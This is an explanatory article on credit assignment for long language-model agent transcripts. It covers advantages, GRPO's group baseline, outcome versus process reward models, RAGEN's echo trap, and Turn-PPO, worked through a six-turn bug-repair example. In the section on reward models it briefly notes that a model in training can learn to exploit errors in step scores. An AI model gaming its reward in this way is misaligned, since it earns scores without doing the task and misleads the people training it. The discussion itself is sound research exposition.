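# Credit assignment and per-step reward modelling for long language-model agent transcripts

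## What credit assignment is, with a six-turn transcript as the example

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action in a sequence contributed to a result that arrives only at the end. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and learns to favour the actions that brought more reward. There is little to decide when the reward comes right after the action, but when it comes fifty actions later, any of the fifty may have helped or hurt the result.

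Credit assignment became a serious problem for language models once developers began training them as agents, which work on a task over many rounds of tool use. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work from January 2024 to July 2026, counted 56 credit-assignment methods for language models, 31 of them aimed wholly or partly at single agents.

An agent here is a language model inside a program that runs its tool calls (file edits, searches, shell commands) and returns the results to it. A turn is one complete model response plus the tool result or reply that follows it. The transcript is the full record of one attempt: the task, the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the final answer. Many papers call this a "trajectory" or "rollout". Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the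 environment when the attempt ends. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The grader for a coding agent is usually a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, counts a solution as correct only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that passed before. The result becomes the outcome reward, a single grade for the whole transcript, which is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not.

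A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the transcript. Zhang cites one setup on SWE-bench in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). If such an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, the dozens of sound turns after it receive the same penalty. A bad turn in a successful attempt likewise receives the same reward as the turns that made up for it, which may be harder to notice.

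### A bug repair in six turns

In this example, a coding agent has to fix a bug. It gets sidetracked at one point but recovers, and the tests pass, so the outcome reward is 1. Suppose we also knew, after every turn, the probability that the agent would go on to succeed. The probabilities used here are made up for illustration. Real training runs don't provide them, and much of the work in this field goes into estimating them.

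| Turn | What the agent does | Success probability before | Success probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the issue | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | Starts down a wrong path in the wrong file | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | Opens the right file | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| 4 | Writes the fix | 0.55 | 0.90 | +0.35 |
| 5 | Runs the tests, which pass | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |
| 6 | Reports | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

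The changes add up to 0.60, the difference between the starting probability of 0.40 and the outcome of 1. Each probability in between is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the starting probability and the outcome. In a failed attempt from the same start, the changes would add up to −0.40.

Turn 1 scores zero even though reading the issue is useful. The agent almost always reads the issue first, so the starting value of 0.40 already assumes it will. The last column measures how much a turn changed the agent's chance of success, so even a necessary turn can score zero.

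### Policy, value, advantage and the policy gradient

The policy is the model seen as a rule for acting. Given a situation s, it assigns a probability to every action a the model might take.

π(a | s) = the probability of action a in situation s

For an agent, s is the transcript so far. The action can be a single token or a whole response, depending on how finely one divides the transcript into steps.

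The value of a situation is the average outcome reward R from continuing from there in a specified way, usually by letting the same model carry on with the task.

V(s) = E[R | s]

With a reward of 1 or 0, this is just the probability of success, so the two probability columns above are values. Now fix the next action as well and average over everything that could follow it. The result is the action value, Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]. The advantage is the difference between the two:

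A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average from the same point. A competent but routine action, such as the one in turn 1, has an advantage near zero.

Each change in the table is a noisy estimate of an advantage, correct on average if the values are correct. It is noisy because an action value averages over all the tool results that might come back, while the "after" column holds the value once the actual result is known. Turn 5 shows the difference. When the agent runs the tests and they pass, the value rises from 0.90 to 1.00, mostly because the result confirms that the fix from the turn before worked. If the tests had failed, the value would have dropped, and the decision to run them might be worth very little when averaged over both results. When the values come from a learned model, the observed change is called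 the temporal-difference residual.

The policy gradient turns advantages into training. Write J for the average outcome reward that the policy earns. The direction in which to move the model's parameters so as to raise J is:

∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

For each action, ∇ log π is the parameter change that would make that action more probable. The update multiplies this change by the action's advantage, so a positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect. Credit assignment for training means choosing the advantage for each action.

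*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula from an older one, REINFORCE, which multiplies by the return (the sum of all rewards from step t onwards) instead of the advantage. The derivation subtracts a baseline from the return, which can be any number that depends on the situation but not on the action chosen. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so subtracting the same number for every action has no effect on average. A good baseline, such as the value V(s), makes the gradient less noisy. The derivation also shows that tool results drop out of the gradient, because the probability that a test passes once the agent has run it does not depend on the model's parameters. Training therefore directly adjusts only the probabilities of the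 model's own actions.

V(s) traditionally comes from a critic, a second model that learns during training to predict the value. Even with a perfect critic, there are two ways to estimate the advantage of turn 2. The first is the final outcome minus the value before the turn, 1 − 0.40 = +0.60. The second is the value after the turn minus the value before it, 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. Only the second is negative for this harmful turn. Wang and colleagues describe the tradeoff between them. The first uses the actual outcome, so it is unbiased but very noisy. The second is much steadier, but it inherits every error in the critic. A common method, generalized advantage estimation, blends the two with an adjustable weight.

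### One reward at the end gives every token the same return

REINFORCE weights each action by the return that follows it. In an agent transcript with only an outcome reward, all the rewards before the end are zero. Without discounting, the return from every step is therefore the final reward, R, so token 1 and token 131,000 get the same weight.

Discounting would make the numbers differ, but not in a useful way. With a factor of 0.9 per turn, the final reward of 1 counts for 0.66 at turn 2 and 0.73 at turn 3. The difference reflects only each turn's distance from the end, so it would be the same if the agent had opened the right file at turn 2 and the wrong one at turn 3.

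It can look as though the trouble lies in how one cuts up the transcript. *Back to Basics* (2024) contrasts two conventions for training language models: REINFORCE as usually applied to them treats a whole response as one action, while PPO, the best-known algorithm that uses a critic, treats each token as an action. Would the finer cut not give finer credit? With a single undiscounted reward at the end it gives exactly the same gradient. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum:

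R ∇ log p(y) = R Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | earlier tokens) = Σₜ R ∇ log π(yₜ | earlier tokens)

The left side treats the response y as one action with reward R, while the right side treats every token as an action with return R. Jang (2026) set this out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* to correct his earlier remark that the many-action version is noisier. The same algebra covers turns, since dividing the bug repair into six turns only groups the terms of the sum.

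The two versions are no longer equal once there are rewards along the way. The one-action version multiplies every token by the total reward, including rewards the agent earned before writing that token. The token cannot have caused those earlier rewards, so they only add noise. The many-action version counts only the rewards from that token on, and Jang concludes that it has lower variance. He adds that people still train with one score per transcript because good intermediate scores are hard to get, not because they prefer the coarse signal.

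Longer transcripts are a problem under either convention. The variance of a sum of T terms contains T variances and T(T − 1)/2 pairwise covariances, which means 15 pairs for six turns and 2,016 for 64 turns. In the worst case, where the terms tend to err in the same direction, the variance therefore grows with the square of the length.

Every step has the same return, but the advantages still differ because the value before each step differs. Dividing the transcript into turns makes it possible to give each turn different credit, but working out how much each should get requires further information about the steps.

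### GRPO's group baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic, and gives two reasons for leaving it out. A critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token, because usually only the last token of a response receives a reward score.

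GRPO takes its baseline from repetition. The model attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of the group stands in for the value at the start. For attempt i, before any scaling:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the group)

Every token in attempt i then receives that number.

Suppose the agent attempts the bug repair five times and two attempts succeed. The group average is 0.40, so each successful attempt gets 1 − 0.40 = +0.60 and each failed one gets −0.40. If the six-turn transcript is one of the two successes, all six turns get +0.60, including both the wrong path at turn 2 and the fix at turn 4.

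The changes in the table also sum to +0.60, because the group average in this example matches the true starting value. GRPO gets the right total for the transcript but assigns all of it to every turn, whereas dividing it among the turns according to their changes would have given turn 2 a share of −0.10.

This is defensible because GRPO is not inherently biased towards wrong files, and with enough attempts it makes the harmful turn less likely. Suppose many attempts contain the same wrong path at turn 2, and 30 per cent of them succeed while 70 per cent fail. With the baseline held at 0.40, the average push on turn 2 is 0.30 × 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.40 = −0.10, exactly the change in the table.

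Detecting the wrong turn's effect of −0.10 by averaging takes many attempts. A single attempt from that point gives either +0.60 or −0.40, with a standard deviation of about 0.46. Bringing the standard error down to 0.05 takes about 84 attempts through the same wrong turn, and a group has only five. Credit assignment by step is largely an effort to estimate the −0.10 without running the 84 attempts.

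Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat this division separately from the subtraction of the mean, because only the division changes what the training optimises. When k of G attempts succeed and rewards are 1 or 0, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For two successes in five it is 0.49, so +0.60 becomes +1.22 and −0.40 becomes −0.82. With one success in five, the successful attempt would get +2.00. The division raises the advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts end the same way (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook). It does not affect the problem of turn 2, because it multiplies the advantages of all six turns by the same factor.

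A group provides no training signal at all when its attempts all fail or all succeed, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. With a true success rate of 0.40, about 8 per cent of groups of five fail unanimously and another 1 per cent succeed unanimously. Unanimous groups are far more common on harder or easier tasks. Bay and Yearick calculated the rate for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous. A failed attempt in such a group might still contain a good move like turn 3 that later mistakes wasted, but the outcome reward cannot identify it.

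### Outcome reward models and process reward models

In the bug repair the reward comes from running tests. Where no such check exists, developers often train a model to supply the score, and that model can grade at either of two levels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the difference as a difference in inputs and outputs. An outcome reward model takes the problem and the complete response and returns one score:

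r = R(problem, all steps)

A process reward model returns a score for each step, given the steps that came before it:

rᵢ = R(problem, steps 1 to i − 1, step i)

A step here is whatever unit gets its own reward. In the bug repair, each turn is a step, so an outcome reward model would return one number for the whole transcript and a process reward model would return six, one for each turn.

In practice, researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Wang and colleagues use "outcome reward model" for any arrangement in which only the end of a response earns a reward, so a test suite counts as one even though it involves no learned model. Where the reward falls in the transcript and what produced it are therefore best treated as separate questions.

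Early work on both kinds of model used mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that outcome feedback needs fewer labels to produce correct final answers, but that correct reasoning steps require process feedback or something that approximates it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used reward models to pick the best of 500 candidate solutions, and the model trained with step-by-step supervision picked clearly better than those trained with outcome supervision. That result applies to selecting among finished answers. Liu and colleagues consider the case for process reward models weaker in reinforcement learning, because outcome rewards sometimes do better there and a model in training can learn to exploit errors in the step scores.

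*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process reward models now score agent transcripts in addition to mathematical solutions. Agent actions are harder to score than lines of algebra, which are either valid or not. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, and one has to estimate it from how attempts eventually turn out. Looking in the wrong file, as the agent does in turn 2, is a mild example. It is not clearly a mistake, as a dropped minus sign is, because a careful engineer might do it to rule something out.

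So it matters what a step score means. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that record whether a step is correct in itself from labels that record what it is worth for reaching the right final answer. Graders judging correctness could reasonably disagree about turn 2, but would probably all approve of turn 6, which only reports work already done. A model that predicts the chance of success would score turn 2 at 0.30 and turn 6 at 1.00.

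The credit for a turn is the change from the previous turn's number, which is −0.10 for turn 2 and 0 for turn 6. If the numbers themselves were used as rewards, the agent would still be rewarded for the wrong path, only less than for other turns, and would be rewarded most for the last two turns, when the fix was already in place.

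## How language-model agents differ from the settings these methods came from

Before language-model agents existed, researchers used video games and simulated robots to develop the main ideas for dividing a final reward among steps. The reward came late in those settings, but most other aspects of the problem were convenient. Language-model agents also receive their reward late. They lack most of the earlier conveniences but have a few others.

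### Grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trained a model to predict the final reward from a whole sequence of play, then credited each step with its contribution to the prediction. Some of its test problems were tiny. In one, an agent on a 31 × 31 grid can either run away from a time bomb or try to defuse it, which sometimes fails. There are few enough situations that the program can keep a table entry for each situation and move, and average the results over every visit. In another, only the first two of the agent's 20 moves affect the reward, so long sequences in which a couple of decisions determine the outcome predate language-model agents.

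Later experiments used 52 Atari games. The agent trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of play at the console's normal speed. It used every fourth frame, so it made 50 million decisions per game.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies learn to run, with up to 1,000 steps per attempt. These tasks normally give a reward at every step, but Ren and colleagues gave only the total, at the end of each attempt. Because the final reward was a sum of per-step rewards, there was a correct way to divide it among the steps for the method to find.

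### Situations that do not repeat

In a grid world, the agent visits the same cell many times, so the average return after those visits is a good estimate of the cell's value. A simulated robot rarely repeats an exact pose, but poses with nearly equal joint angles usually lead to similar returns. A small network can therefore average over similar poses, and Ren and colleagues used one with only two layers.

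For a language-model agent, the situation is the entire transcript so far. Suppose all five attempts at the bug repair begin by reading the issue. Each attempt words its first response a little differently, so after turn 1 there are five different histories, each visited once. The attempts share only the starting situation, which is why GRPO can average over them there but not later. Similar situations are also a weaker guide to each other than they are for a robot, because one wrong character in a file path can matter more than a page of different reasoning.

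Some methods treat two steps as starting from the same state when the environment looks the same, which suits text games and shopping sites. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a framework for training agents from what happens after each action, says that the states of terminal agents are hard to cluster.

The model may not see the whole history. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that the program around the model can summarise or discard earlier material to fit a long task into a short context. At turn 50 the model may no longer see what it did at turn 3, and the value of its situation then depends partly on what the summary kept.

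### Going back to an earlier point

The most direct way to measure a step's value is to return to the moment before it, try something else and compare the results. This is easy in a game or a physics simulator, because the program can save and reload its state.

Feeding the first three turns of the bug repair back to the model restores the text but not the repository, which can be restored only if someone saved the files as they stood after turn 3. Zhang lists harder cases: web pages change between visits, services fail or limit the number of requests, and a human user won't give the same reply twice. Even where a reset is possible, starting a container or loading a codebase can take seconds to minutes. The model's internal state may also differ slightly, because processing a text again doesn't always reproduce the state the model had when it generated that text.

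The old assumption that anyone can branch from any point holds for some agents, such as a coding agent in a container with saved snapshots, but fails for others, such as an agent that has just sent an email.

### The part of the environment the agent cannot see

A simulated robot normally receives its own joint positions and speeds, which are nearly all the information relevant to its task. A coding agent receives a file's contents only after opening it, and an agent querying a database receives the query results but not the full tables.

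This makes it hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck. Zhang distinguishes three cases: errors made with enough information, gaps that no available action could have filled, and sensible exploration that happened to find nothing. Turn 2 of the bug repair could be any of the three. Suppose bugs of this kind are in the first file seven times out of ten, but in this repository the bug is in the second. Opening the first file was still the better choice given what the agent knew. But reruns of this repository from turn 2 will keep showing that opening the second file works better, because the bug stays in the same file. Only an average over many repositories would show that the first file is the better choice.

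Only 10 of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full explicitly address partial observation, while 32 address the lack of checks on intermediate steps. Zhang also proves that when something relevant is hidden, the text of a transcript may not be enough to determine even whether a step's credit is positive or negative.

### Pass or fail is usually not a sum

Ren and colleagues assume that the final reward is approximately a sum of per-step rewards, each depending only on the current state and action:

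R ≈ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

This is natural for the distance a robot has run, since the metres covered in each step add up to the total, but it suits a test suite much less well.

Take a bug that needs two edits in two different files, where the tests pass only if both edits are right. Suppose each edit is right in half of all attempts, independently of the other. The best fit that gives each correct edit a fixed reward is:

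predicted outcome = −0.25 + 0.5 (if the first edit is right) + 0.5 (if the second edit is right)

| First edit | Second edit | Actual outcome | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0.75 |

The prediction is off by 0.25 in every row, and more data won't reduce the error. The second edit is worth 1 if the first is right and 0 if the first is wrong, so no single value for the second edit fits both cases.

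Letting the reward for the second edit depend on the first removes the error, and this is easy with a language-model agent because the state already contains the history. But many different reward schemes are then exact. One gives 0 for a correct first edit and 1 for a correct second edit that follows it. Another gives 0.5 for a correct first edit, then adds 0.5 if the second is correct or subtracts 0.5 if it is wrong. Both add up to the right outcome in all four cases. Requiring the rewards to sum to the outcome now does little to constrain how it is divided, since putting the whole reward on the last step also meets that requirement.

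A grader can give partial credit by rewarding the fraction of tests that pass. That reward is summed over tests rather than steps, so the transcript still receives a single reward.

### Long actions of different kinds

The agent in the grid world has four moves, whereas a single turn by a software agent can run to thousands of tokens. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a credit-assignment method for software agents, limits each turn to 8,192 tokens for repairing issues and 16,384 for writing whole repositories. Two attempts almost never contain the same action, so averaging over repeated uses of an action fails for the same reason as averaging over repeated states.

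An agent's actions also serve different purposes, such as planning, choosing a tool, writing the tool's input, recovering from an error and reporting to the user. In the bug repair, turn 3 found information and turn 4 used it. The value of a search query depends on what it returns, as Zhang notes, whereas an edit can be right or wrong before anyone runs it. A scorer that works well on one kind of action may therefore not work on another.

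### Fewer attempts, and fewer repeated experiments

Training an agent takes a lot of compute, but it can still involve many attempts. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated everyday applications by writing and running Python. They had only 90 training tasks, but each of 90 updates used 32 attempts at every task, for a total of 259,200 attempts of up to 50 turns each. That is at most about 13 million turns, compared with 50 million decisions for one Atari game.

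The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in numbers, since a language model must write a response at every turn and a sandbox must execute it. Credit assignment also depends on how many attempts pass through the same point. Measuring the effect of turn 2 would take about 84 such attempts. An update in this run had 32 attempts per task, all sharing only the start, and most training runs use smaller groups. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, used groups of ten.

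The compute needed to train agents also limits how often researchers repeat their experiments. Ren and colleagues drew their learning curves from 30 runs with different random starts. Pu and colleagues ran each variant of their method once. Of the 27 agent and multi-agent papers that Zhang checked, nine reported repeated training runs. Papers therefore often report a difference of one or two points between agent-training methods without an error bar.

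### Most intermediate steps have no check

In the MuJoCo experiments, true per-step rewards existed, but the researchers hid them. An agent's turns have no such rewards, and most turns can't be checked the way a line of algebra can. In the bug repair, only turn 5 has an objective result.

This removes the usual training labels for a process reward model. It also removes the usual way to check whether credit was divided correctly, since there is no hidden answer to compare the division with.

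### How long the transcripts are

Zhang gives typical lengths for several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Primary-school mathematics | 1 | 200–800 |
| MATH | Competition problems of mixed difficulty | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| AIME | Harder competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| ALFWorld, WebShop | Household tasks in text; a simulated shop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
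| WebArena | Tasks on working copies of websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to real software projects | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Agent transcripts are long compared with solutions to mathematics problems. Compared with a full MuJoCo attempt, one of the original settings, a 100-turn transcript is a tenth as long if each turn counts as a step, but hundreds of times longer if each token does. Whether an older method can handle the length therefore depends heavily on what it treats as a step.

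Zhang remarks that researchers have tested current credit-assignment methods on transcripts of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. This is still true of much of the literature, but work on software agents is becoming an exception. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) trains agents on repository tasks using scores from written rubrics, and describes these tasks as spanning tens to hundreds of steps. *SWE-MILE* (September 2026) gives credit for milestones and covers both issue repair and the generation of whole repositories. These tasks are more relevant tests of long-range credit assignment than WebShop.

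Longer transcripts make the gradient noisier, but how much noisier also depends on the baseline and on how strongly errors at different turns are correlated. Zhang says at one point that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but later in the same survey makes the safer statement that no universal multiplier exists.

### RAGEN and the echo trap

A frequently cited example of outcome rewards going wrong comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*. They trained small Qwen models on four tasks:

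- Bandit, a single choice between two options with uncertain payoffs
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which a bad push can be irreversible
- Frozen Lake, a walk across a grid on which moves sometimes slip
- WebShop, the simulated shop in the table above

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three tasks and one with 3 billion for WebShop. They used either GRPO or PPO with its token-by-token critic to raise the total reward of the whole attempt. Training ran for 100 to 200 rounds, each with 16 attempts from each of eight starting points and at most five turns per attempt.

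Performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. Early responses to the Bandit task contained varied reasoning about the two options, but later ones repeated a fixed template. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. Training makes the model produce a rewarded pattern more often, until its attempts are too similar for it to learn anything else from them.

On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards between attempts gave some warning of the collapse. It fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90. The size of the gradient jumped around the time of the collapse or after it, and recovery was unlikely after these jumps.

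The models also reasoned less. On Sokoban, the average reasoning passage shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that a late, sparse reward cannot distinguish good reasoning from lucky trial and error, and they found attempts with incoherent reasoning that still earned high rewards.

RAGEN's results only partly support Zhang's reading of these problems as a failure of credit assignment. Zhang argues that agents repeat themselves because the signal for a whole attempt is too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones. But training also collapsed on Bandit, which has only one turn and so no sequence of turns to divide credit among. Reasoning shrank on Bandit too, from 66 tokens to 18. PPO's finer estimates delayed the collapse on Bandit and Sokoban but didn't prevent it, and GRPO was more stable than PPO on Frozen Lake. Both methods worked on WebShop,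 which has several turns.

The remedy that helped most clearly was to train only on the starting points where rewards varied most between attempts. When Wang and colleagues tried this on Frozen Lake with PPO, dropping the quarter with the least variation extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and dropping half avoided the collapse. This result also points to something other than credit assignment, because the filtering changes which tasks supply the training signal but not how the reward is divided within an attempt.

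The study's main experiments also use only five turns and models of at most 3 billion parameters, far below the scale at which people now train agents. Zhang cites the study for the SWE-bench figure of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens given in the first section, but SWE-bench is not among the study's four tasks, so that figure needs another source.

### Outcome-only training at 50 turns and beyond

Pu and colleagues aimed to show that outcome-only training can achieve better results than most people think. Their reward on AppWorld was 1 if the final state passed every test and 0 otherwise. On the standard test tasks, with 50 turns allowed, training raised the average success rate from 22.8 to 79.5 per cent. Allowing 100 turns at test time raised it to 83.2 per cent. The submitted run scored 86.9 and led the public leaderboard in February 2026.

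The approach also worked for software repair, with up to 80 turns in training. A 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3 to 47.9 per cent. The reward had one extra level, −0.2 for attempts that produced no usable patch, but each transcript still received a single reward.

Their diagnosis starts from GRPO's unanimous groups, which teach nothing. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains at least one success and one failure is:

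P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

On a hard task where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 34 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for a group of 32. When a group of n attempts contains a single success, dividing by the standard deviation gives that success an advantage of √(n − 1). In a group of 32, this is about 5.6, while each failure gets about −0.18. One lucky transcript can therefore dominate the update. Pu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found hard tasks harmful because their groups were too small, and mistook this for a limit of outcome rewards.

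They retrained the model with one ingredient changed at a time:

| Change | Effect on success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Split each batch of attempts into two successive updates | −17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for drifting from the original model | −7.0 |
| Leave out the hardest tasks | −6.0 |
| Average the loss per attempt instead of over all tokens | −5.4 |
| Pay for the fraction of tests passed | −1.8 |

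The first result agrees with RAGEN, where training also went better on fresh attempts than on reused ones. The third result disagrees with RAGEN, which reports better results after removing the drift penalty, whereas Pu and colleagues found that without it the model's outputs lost their variety after about 70 updates. They attribute the need for the penalty to repeated training on the same few tasks. That is plausible for a pool of 90 tasks, but neither study tests it directly.

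These results show that outcome-only training can work over dozens of turns. They don't show that step-level credit is useless, because no row of the table tests it. Partial credit for tests passed still grades the whole transcript. Pu and colleagues list lower AppWorld scores for two step-level methods, 66.2 and 72.6, but those methods trained an older and larger model in different ways. Moving to groups of eight also cuts the number of attempts to a quarter, so the 16.4-point loss combines the effects of group size and less data.

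By contrast, *OpenClaw-RL* cites RLAnything, a 2026 study in which agents for graphical interfaces, text games and coding consistently did better with step scores added to the outcome reward than with the outcome reward alone. Zhang reports that ArCHer, an early two-level method with a critic that evaluates whole turns, learned effective multi-turn behaviour where standard PPO with outcome rewards had failed. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and conclude that single pass-or-fail signals become less informative as tasks get longer.

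*OpenClaw-RL* also argues that an outcome reward provides a training signal only at the last step. This is wrong as stated, because every turn gets a signal. The objection should be that the signal is the same for all turns.

The remaining question is mostly whether step-level credit saves compute overall. To do so, it has to match the results of averaging with few enough attempts to offset the compute used by the judge, the critic or the extra reruns. Zhang found no systematic comparison of the two at a fixed amount of compute, and guesses that finer credit helps more as transcripts get longer. Pu and colleagues used 259,200 attempts to train on 90 tasks, so a more efficient method could save a lot of compute.

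### What language models make easier

Except on the hardest tasks, a language-model agent can already succeed sometimes when training begins, so it has successes to learn from. The 9-billion-parameter model that Pu and colleagues trained on software repair could fix 31.3 per cent of the issues beforehand. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on WebShop went smoothly because the model began with high rewards. An Atari agent, by contrast, starts out knowing nothing about the game and may need a long time to find any reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave theirs a special exploration strategy and a memory that kept rare rewarded episodes for further training.

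A transcript is also mostly text, so another language model can read it and judge the agent's steps. If the agent writes "this function isn't called anywhere, so the bug must be elsewhere" when it leaves a file, the judge can see why it left and assess whether the reason was sound, which it could hardly do from a list of joint angles. Zhang regards such judges as something classical reinforcement learning never had. Their scores are still judgments about a step, which may differ from the step's effect on the outcome.

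Finally, the people who build training tasks often have a reference answer that the agent doesn't see but that a critic used only in training can. SWEET-RL, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, trains a critic with access to this kind of information, and CriticSearch shows a judge the correct answer and the full transcript before it scores each search. In the bug repair, a judge with the reference patch could identify the file opened at turn 3 as the one that needs changing. However, the patch is only one way to fix the bug, and the judge may give a low score to a turn that was leading to an equally good fix.

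## Choosing the unit that receives the reward

Scoring the steps of a transcript first requires deciding what counts as a step. Zhang arranges the options in a hierarchy, from the whole transcript to turns, segments (stretches of text within one response) and tokens. One can also group several turns into a phase.

| Unit | What it can separate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The file name in a command from the words around it | Thousands of tiny credits to estimate |
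| Reasoning segment | A sound plan from a badly written command in the same response | Free text has no obvious boundaries |
| Turn | One decision from the next | Thousands of tokens may share a score |
| Group of turns | Finding the bug from fixing it | A mistake and its correction can cancel out |
| Whole transcript | A good attempt from a bad one | Every turn gets the same credit |

Turns have the practical advantage that the log already marks where they begin and end. New information from the environment also arrives between turns.

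### Smaller units and noisier estimates

The credit for a unit is the value after it minus the value before it. If each value estimate is typically off by 0.05 and the errors are independent, the credit is typically off by about 0.07, whatever the unit's size. Turn 2 of the bug repair has a true credit of −0.10, which is just large enough to detect despite that error. If that credit is divided over 100 tokens, it averages −0.001 per token, which is too small to detect. A learned critic's per-token credits are more accurate than this because its errors on neighbouring tokens are similar and partly cancel, but it still has to detect much smaller changes than it would for whole turns.

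When the values come from rerunning the agent, evaluating more points leaves fewer reruns for each. If 600 reruns are split across six points, each point gets 100, and the standard error is at most 0.05. If they are split across 100 points, each gets six, and the standard error can reach 0.20, twice the size of the effect at turn 2.

Larger units avoid some of this noise but lose detail. Merging turns 2 and 3 combines their credits of −0.10 and +0.25 into +0.15. Training on this transcript then makes the wrong path more likely and gives too little reward for opening the right file. Merging also removes the intermediate value of 0.30, which showed that the first turn hurt and the second helped.

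As with GRPO, the wrong path still averages −0.10 over many attempts. But estimating that average takes more attempts, because the score for turn 2 now includes chance variation from turn 3. Merging turns 3 and 4 would do less harm, since both helped.

### Turn-PPO

Most PPO training for agents treats each token as an action, a habit carried over from tasks with a single response. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, treat the whole response as one action. The critic gives one value per turn, at the point where the model has the latest tool result and is about to write. In its simplest form, the advantage of turn n is:

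Aₙ = γVₙ₊₁ − Vₙ

Here γ is the discount per turn, and the last turn gets R − V instead. With a perfect critic and no discount, the formula reproduces the last column of the bug-repair table.

Li and colleagues argue that estimating values is harder for a token-level critic because each new state adds one token within a response but an entire tool result between responses. They expect a critic trained on both kinds of change to drift towards averaged values. This is plausible, though their evidence is the rewards the agents earned, and they don't measure the critic's errors.

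One could also work out an advantage for each turn and simply copy it onto the turn's tokens. Turn-PPO differs from this in how it limits updates. PPO makes several updates from one batch of attempts, so the model drifts away from the version that wrote them. For each action, PPO divides the new probability by the old one, and stops pushing once this ratio has moved too far (beyond 0.8 or 1.2 in these experiments). With copied scores, every token has its own ratio. In Turn-PPO, the response has a single ratio, the product of its tokens' ratios:

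r(response) = r(token 1) × r(token 2) × … × r(token n)

If every token in a 100-token response has become 1 per cent more likely, each token's ratio is 1.01, so with copied scores the model continues to train on all 100 tokens. The product of those ratios is about 2.7, so Turn-PPO stops raising the probability of the whole response. Before the model's probabilities change, every ratio is 1 and the two versions push a response in the same direction.

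In the experiments, Turn-PPO blocked far more updates than token-level PPO, and Li and colleagues credit this with steadier training. The limit becomes very strict for long responses because the token ratios are multiplied together. For example, 100 token ratios of 1.01 give a turn ratio of about 2.7. Li and colleagues mention taking the geometric mean of the token ratios instead, which would bring the turn ratio back to 1.01.

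The choice of unit also changes the effect of a discount. A factor of 0.99 leaves 90 per cent of the reward after ten turns but practically nothing after 5,000 tokens. The same applies to λ, the adjustable weight in generalized advantage estimation. Li and colleagues argue that token-level PPO needs both set to 1, while a discount of 0.99 and a λ of 0.9 worked well per turn.

With no discount and λ at 0.9, turn 2 gets +0.48, because its score still includes most of the later gains. So the wrong path gets a positive score in this transcript even when the turn is the unit and the critic is perfect.

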